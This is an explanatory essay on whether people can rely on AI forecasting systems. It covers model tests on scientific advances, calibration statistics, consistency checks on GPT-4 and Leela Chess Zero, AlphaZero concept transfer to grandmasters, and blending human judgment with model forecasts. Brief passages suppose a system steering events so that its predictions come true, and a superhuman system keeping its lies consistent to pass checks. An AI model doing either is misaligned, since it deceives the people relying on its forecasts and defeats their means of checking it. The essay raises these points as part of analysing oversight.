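AI systems that do research might also be good at predicting what research will achieve. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested six language models on 4,760 scientific advances that appeared between January 2024 and March 2026. They asked the models whether an advance would happen by a certain date, which of four approaches would achieve it, how they would solve the problem themselves, and when the result would appear.

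One of the advances was a type of drug that strengthens the painkilling effects of morphine and fentanyl in mice without worsening their effects on breathing and the heart. GPT-5.4 predicted that nobody would show this by December 2025, and it chose the wrong one of the four approaches. It expected the result in November 2029, but the result appeared in December 2025.

The models did best at choosing between approaches. GPT-5.4 picked the right approach 79% of the time for advances that came after its training data ended, compared with 25% for guessing. No model got more than 53% right when predicting whether an advance would happen, while always answering "no" would have scored 57%. Many of the false claims in that test were true ones with a detail changed, and in some cases perhaps only the experiment could have shown which version was correct.

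All six models also predicted dates that were too late, with median errors from four months to more than two years. Part of this error probably comes from how the researchers chose the advances. Suppose a hundred advances are each equally likely to come at any time in the next ten years. A sensible forecaster would put the median date for each at five years. A test that ends after two years will include only the twenty or so advances that have happened by then, after one year on average. Her dates for these will be four years too late on average, although her forecasts for the full hundred were as good as they could be.

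Wu and colleagues also compared the models with people on 100 advances in AI, giving both the same background documents. People correctly judged whether an advance would happen 73% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 52.5% of the time. People chose the right approach 67% of the time, compared with 40% for GPT-4o. But GPT-4o was an old model by then, with training data that ended in October 2023. On the full set of advances, GPT-5.4 was much better than GPT-4o at choosing approaches, so it might match or beat people at that task, but it was no better at judging whether an advance would happen. The people took the test after many of the advances had occurred. The researchers told them to skip any they recognised, but some may have partly remembered the answers.

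The researchers also posed some questions whose answers nobody knew yet, which avoids both the problem of memory and the bias towards early advances. In April 2026 the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of how well AI agents operate a computer, was 79.6%, and the models had to predict when a system would reach 83%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% in May, earlier than any of the forecasting models had predicted. This is only one question, which the researchers chose as an illustration, but the models made the same kind of mistake as the human experts who forecast LiveCodeBench Pro.

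## Relying on forecasts whose reasoning people cannot follow

Suppose a health minister asks an AI system how likely a flu epidemic is this winter, and it gives a probability of 70%. She can't follow the analysis behind the figure but announces it as her forecast, which it is under the definition used so far.

The minister has no way to judge the 70% itself. A forecaster who had worked it out from past winters could name the facts that would lower her estimate to 40%. The minister can only know things about the system, for example that its past forecasts were well calibrated. People's ability to predict events with superhuman systems therefore depends largely on whether they can recognise a reliable system without following its reasoning.

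### Checking the record

The obvious test is to collect all the forecasts a system made at one probability and count how many of the events happened. If the true rate is p and the n events are independent, the standard error of the observed share is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 100 forecasts at 90%, that is √(0.9 × 0.1/100) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points. If the true rate were only 80%, the user would expect to count about 80 events, which is more than three standard errors below 90, so 100 forecasts are enough to reveal a serious error.

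They are not enough at 1%. The table gives the chance of each count in 100 forecasts:

| Events that happen | If the true rate is 1% | If the true rate is 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 5% |
| 1 | 37% | 15% |
| 2 | 18% | 23% |
| 3 or more | 8% | 58% |

If a system gives 100 events a 1% chance each and is well calibrated, about one of them should happen. But if the true risk is 3%, there is still about a one-in-five chance that no more than one will happen. It takes about 500 such forecasts to tell the two rates apart fairly reliably. The Brier score does not help, because forecasting 1% when the true risk is 3% adds only 0.0004 to the expected score. Yet an insurer can lose money through this error. If it charges $15,000 for $1 million of cover, it makes an average of $5,000 per policy when the risk is 1%, but loses an average of $15,000 when the risk is 3%.

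Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, checked 50 sets of machine-written questions by hand and found no faulty ones. They solved (1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.05, which gives p = 5.8%, so the true fault rate could still be nearly 6%. By the same reasoning, someone who wants to confirm that a kind of disaster has a yearly risk below one in a thousand needs about 3,000 comparable years without such a disaster.

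Even a long record may contain less evidence than it seems. A hundred forecasts about companies' profits in the same recession are closer to one test than to a hundred. By the time a ten-year forecast can be checked, the developers will have replaced the system that made it. Yet people want forecasts for decisions whose results are that far off. A co-founder of FutureSearch told The Straits Times that some customers might use forecasts to choose which medical treatments to fund, and such research can take a decade to produce results.

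Track records are most useful when the questions are frequent and the answers come quickly. In *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street*, the journalist Jeff John Roberts (2026) reports on his November 2026 test of Samaya, a start-up that claimed to predict companies' quarterly earnings better than Wall Street analysts. Samaya won 40 times out of 50. Someone tossing a coin would do that well about once in 85,000 attempts. But American companies usually report slightly higher earnings than analysts expect, so a rule that added a little to every analyst estimate might also have won most of these contests. A record has to be compared with what a simple method would have achieved on the same questions.

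Small samples can also make a good forecaster look bad. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a common measure of calibration that groups forecasts into narrow bands and averages the gap between forecast and outcome in each. If a band contains only five forecasts of 50%, a perfectly calibrated forecaster will show a gap of 19 percentage points on average. Lee and colleagues partly blame small samples for 2024 claims that language models had nearly matched superforecasters. In other early tests, the models had already seen the answers.

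A good track record can justify trusting a system's forecasts on questions like next week's rain or next quarter's sales, but not on rare, distant or unprecedented events. A user who trusts its forecasts of those events is assuming that skill on ordinary questions carries over. Even a very good record doesn't prove that the system is only forecasting, because a system whose forecasts influence events could have built its record by steering events toward its predictions.

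### Checking forecasts against each other

Some errors come to light without any outcomes. Suppose a system gives a party a 60% chance of winning an election (A), a 50% chance of raising taxes if it wins (B given A), and a 40% chance of both winning and raising taxes. The rules of probability require

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) = 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3

so at least one of the three forecasts is wrong, and nobody has to wait for the election to find out. If the system traded at these odds, anyone could take money from it. Half a contract on the party winning costs 30 cents and pays 50 cents if it wins. Those 50 cents then buy a contract that pays $1 if taxes go up. The trader has paid 30 cents for a bet that the system values at 40, so she can sell the system the same bet and keep 10 cents whatever happens.

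*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed that when people can't judge a system's individual answers, they can test whether its answers to related questions are consistent. For example, a system that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. GPT-4 often failed such tests. It sometimes forecast that a sporting record would get worse from one year to the next, which is impossible.

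Fluri and colleagues also tested Leela Chess Zero because, unlike GPT-4 at forecasting, it is far better than any person at its task. Rotating or mirroring a chessboard without pawns doesn't change who is winning, as long as neither side can castle. Across 200,000 such positions, doing so still changed Leela's evaluation by more than 0.05, on a scale from −1 to 1, in 20.2% of cases, and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%, or about 180 positions. In a position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68%, but its estimate fell to zero after the move it had recommended. A beginner can recognise these mistakes. Giving Leela eight times as much search reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

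Such checks also work for rare and distant events that a track record can't cover. A system that gives a 1% chance of a new pandemic in each of the next ten years is inconsistent if it also gives a 30% chance of one within the decade, because the yearly chances add up to only 10%.

Three years after the proposal, AI forecasters still contradict themselves, mostly because they answer each question separately. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a system that gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one percentage point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. The smallest change that removes the contradiction is to move both forecasts to 45%. If the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already right and the change makes it worse. The total squared error over the two questions still falls, from 0.04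 to 0.025, but that doesn't help someone who only cares about the first.

Yuan and colleagues tried to use the reasons behind the forecasts to decide which ones to change. They took 1,587 questions from ForecastBench and had an AI model write related questions for each, such as the opposite outcome. GPT-5.1 then searched the web and answered them all. Finally, the researchers trained a smaller model to read the forecasts and GPT-5.1's written reasons together and produce new probabilities. They compared this method with several others:

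| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of the rule that probabilities add up to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | −9.3% | −86% |
| Same, without a reward for consistency | −9.7% | −52% |
| Smallest correction that removes all contradictions | −2.8% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1, asked to remove all contradictions | +4.0% | −100% |

GPT-5.1's forecasts got worse after it removed every contradiction. Rewarding the trained model for consistency made its forecasts more coherent but not noticeably more accurate.

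A forecaster's predictions can be consistent with one another and still be wrong. If a system accepts a forged report that a country is about to default on its debts, its forecasts for that country's currency, banks and elections may all agree and all be mistaken. Someone who gives every event and its opposite a 50% chance also passes the simplest consistency check, that the two probabilities add up to 100%, without knowing anything about the events.

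A failed consistency check proves that at least one forecast is wrong, but not which one. Passing is much weaker evidence that the forecasts are right. Yuan and colleagues cite work by Paleka and colleagues in which more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate, but that link may weaken once developers train systems to pass the checks. Fluri and colleagues hope that the checks could also catch dishonest answers, assuming that it is easier to be consistent when telling the truth, but a superhuman system might easily keep its lies consistent.

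### Can people learn what the machine has found?

People would not have to take a system's forecasts on trust if they could learn the patterns it uses. Chess is again the best test. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found that it still developed internal representations that corresponded closely to many human chess concepts. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that the program had and people lacked, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

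AlphaZero turns each position into a long list of numbers. According to the preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), the researchers searched these numbers for patterns that explained a whole sequence of moves. They kept a pattern only if it contained something absent from human games and if they could teach it to another AI system. Each grandmaster then went through three rounds, with four puzzles for each of three or four concepts:

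1. The grandmaster chose a move in each puzzle, without help.
2. The grandmaster studied AlphaZero's move and calculations for the same puzzles.
3. The grandmaster solved new puzzles on the same concepts.

In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop forward to provoke a pawn advance, planning to retreat the bishop once the pawn attacked it. The advance left Black's king weaker many moves later. The grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to the retreat square, and called AlphaZero's idea "clever" after seeing it.

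The four grandmasters' scores rose from 0% to 42%, from 33% to 58%, from 25% to 42% and from 38% to 44%. Each had only 12 to 16 puzzles per round, so the smallest gain is a single puzzle. Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. All four had the lesson, so the scores don't show how well they would have done on the new puzzles without it, and the new puzzles may have been easier. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. In the last round, grandmasters often mentioned that move in their notes but decided against it. One of them found AlphaZero's move for a concept in the first round but missed it for the same concept in the last.

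The study is good evidence that people can learn some machine knowledge. It can't show how much, because the researchers picked concepts that looked teachable and taught them to some of the best players in the world. The grandmasters also didn't become nearly as strong as AlphaZero.

Forecasting systems built on language models are easier to learn from in one respect, because they already write their reasons in English. When Yuan and colleagues removed these written reasons from their method, the improvement in the Brier score fell from 9.3% to 2.7%. So the reasons contained useful information that the probabilities did not, whether or not they produced the forecasts. A person can learn from one sentence that a Nigerian university union usually gives the government extra time after a warning strike, but a pattern that takes billions of numbers to describe may be impossible to summarize this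 way.

### Adding human judgment

A user who can't check a forecast might still hope to improve it by adding her own judgment. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) tested this with 30 technology projects raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Over three days in the autumn of 2025, before anyone knew the outcomes, language models, 346 managers and three investors with business-school training predicted which projects would raise the most. They all used the same anonymous summaries of about 500 words.

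The researchers scored each predicted ranking by its correlation with the actual one, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.74, the best investor 0.45, and the managers' combined ranking 0.19. Combining Gemini's ranking with the best investor's lowered Gemini's score to 0.67. Tech Times' *AI Predicts Startup Success Better Than Expert Panels* (2026) quotes Csaszar, a professor at the University of Michigan: "If you include a human in the mix, performance decreases."

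Thirty projects are too few to support that conclusion. Even the gap between Gemini and the best investor had a p-value of 0.063, just above the usual 0.05 threshold, so the much smaller drop from 0.74 to 0.67 could easily be luck. Gemini was also the best of about twenty models, which nobody knew until the results were in. When the researchers retested the models on 26 other projects, the correlation between the two rankings was only about 0.54, so a company that has to choose its model beforehand can't count on picking the best one.

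Reports of the study also differ on how well the people did. Gemini ordered 79% of project pairs correctly. The preprint gives the best investor's score as 67% in one place and roughly 60% in another, and NYU Stern's *Research Highlights* repeats the lower figure. A correlation of 0.45 is more consistent with 67%. The managers ranked the whole list badly but were good at spotting the big successes. Their top five projects raised 85% as much as the true top five, compared with 50% for the best investor's choices. Several leading models did about as well as the managers on this measure, the most important one for someone looking for a few big winners.

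Simple algebra shows when a person's judgment should help. Let m be the typical error of the machine's forecasts and h the typical error of the person's, both measured against the true probability, and let r be the correlation between their errors. If neither is biased, the person deserves some weight whenever

r < m/h

Suppose the machine is typically off by 10 percentage points and the person by 20. If their errors are uncorrelated, a simple average is off by 11.2 points, which is worse than the machine alone, but a blend with 80% of the weight on the machine is off by only 8.9. If the correlation is 0.5, the best blend gives the person no weight. Csaszar and colleagues used simple averages and voting, so their result doesn't show that giving human judgment less weight would have made the forecasts less accurate. They also note that they did not test people and machines working together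 while making the forecast.

Alur and colleagues got the opposite result, with a blend of their AI system's forecasts and the market price beating the price alone. The algebra can account for both results. Their system was less accurate than the market but seems to have made partly different mistakes, while the investors were much less accurate than Gemini and had read the same 500 words. To find the right weights in practice, the user needs a track record for both forecasters, so she can again do this only for kinds of questions that come up often.

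A person can probably improve an AI system's forecast more by supplying a missing fact than by adjusting the probability by feel. *Telling the Future* reports that AI agents can't always read web pages that people can, so a forecaster who gives the system the contents of such a page may improve the forecast. Talking to a language model doesn't guarantee better predictions. Csaszar and colleagues cite an experiment by Kanis and colleagues in which using one changed how broadly and deeply people thought about a business decision but did not necessarily make their predictions more accurate.

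### Is prediction without understanding enough?

There is a good case that people can act on a forecast without understanding the reasoning behind it. Suppose evacuating a town costs $1 million and would prevent $20 million of losses if a flood came. The mayor should order it whenever the chance of a flood is above 5%, whatever the reasons for the forecast. Medicine has long worked in a similar way. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it relieved pain, because they could see that it did. On this view, which is close to Breiman's defence of black boxes, a mayor who ignored a well-tested flood forecast until somebody explained it would be putting lives at risk needlessly.

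*Telling the Future* objects that a single probability is of little use to decision-makers, who also need to know why an event is likely and what would make it more or less so. For example, a 10% chance of a flood doesn't tell a mayor whether a flood barrier would work. But she could ask the system for the chance of a flood with the barrier and without it, so more forecasts might meet this objection even if she couldn't follow the reasoning behind them. However, she could never check both forecasts, because the town will either build the barrier or not.

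The more serious objection is that a forecaster without understanding can fail when conditions change, and nobody will notice. Csaszar and colleagues describe business scholars, including Teppo Felin and Todd Zenger, who think foresight depends on new theories rather than patterns in old data. These scholars expect AI systems to miss the most important turning points. Csaszar and colleagues accept that their results don't refute this view, because Kickstarter projects are standardised and their outcomes are known within weeks. A project's success also depends on the choices of thousands of ordinary customers, which may follow familiar patterns.

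How long a failure goes unnoticed depends on how fast the outcomes arrive. Suppose a system's 90% forecasts start coming true only 70% of the time. A user who checks these forecasts in batches of 20, and becomes suspicious when 15 or fewer come true, has about a 76% chance of catching the change in the first batch after it. She will also raise a false alarm in about 4% of batches when nothing is wrong. A batch takes 20 days if she learns one outcome a day, but 20 years if she learns one a year, and conditions may have changed again by then.

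Comparing several systems could give an earlier warning, but only if they make different mistakes. In the Kickstarter test, most versions of GPT-5 produced very similar rankings, with correlations as high as 0.97, so their agreement added little information. Someone who understands the process can sometimes foresee a failure, as with the tide tables and the estuary barrier. But if the only alternative to an opaque forecast is a human theory with a poor record, rejecting the forecast means relying on a theory that is also unreliable.

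Relying on opaque forecasts is much easier to justify when people can discover and correct errors quickly. A shop that orders too much bread because its forecasts have stopped working will find out the same week and can go back to ordering by hand. A government that uses a thirty-year forecast to set the pension age may not learn that the forecast was wrong until the people it affected have retired.
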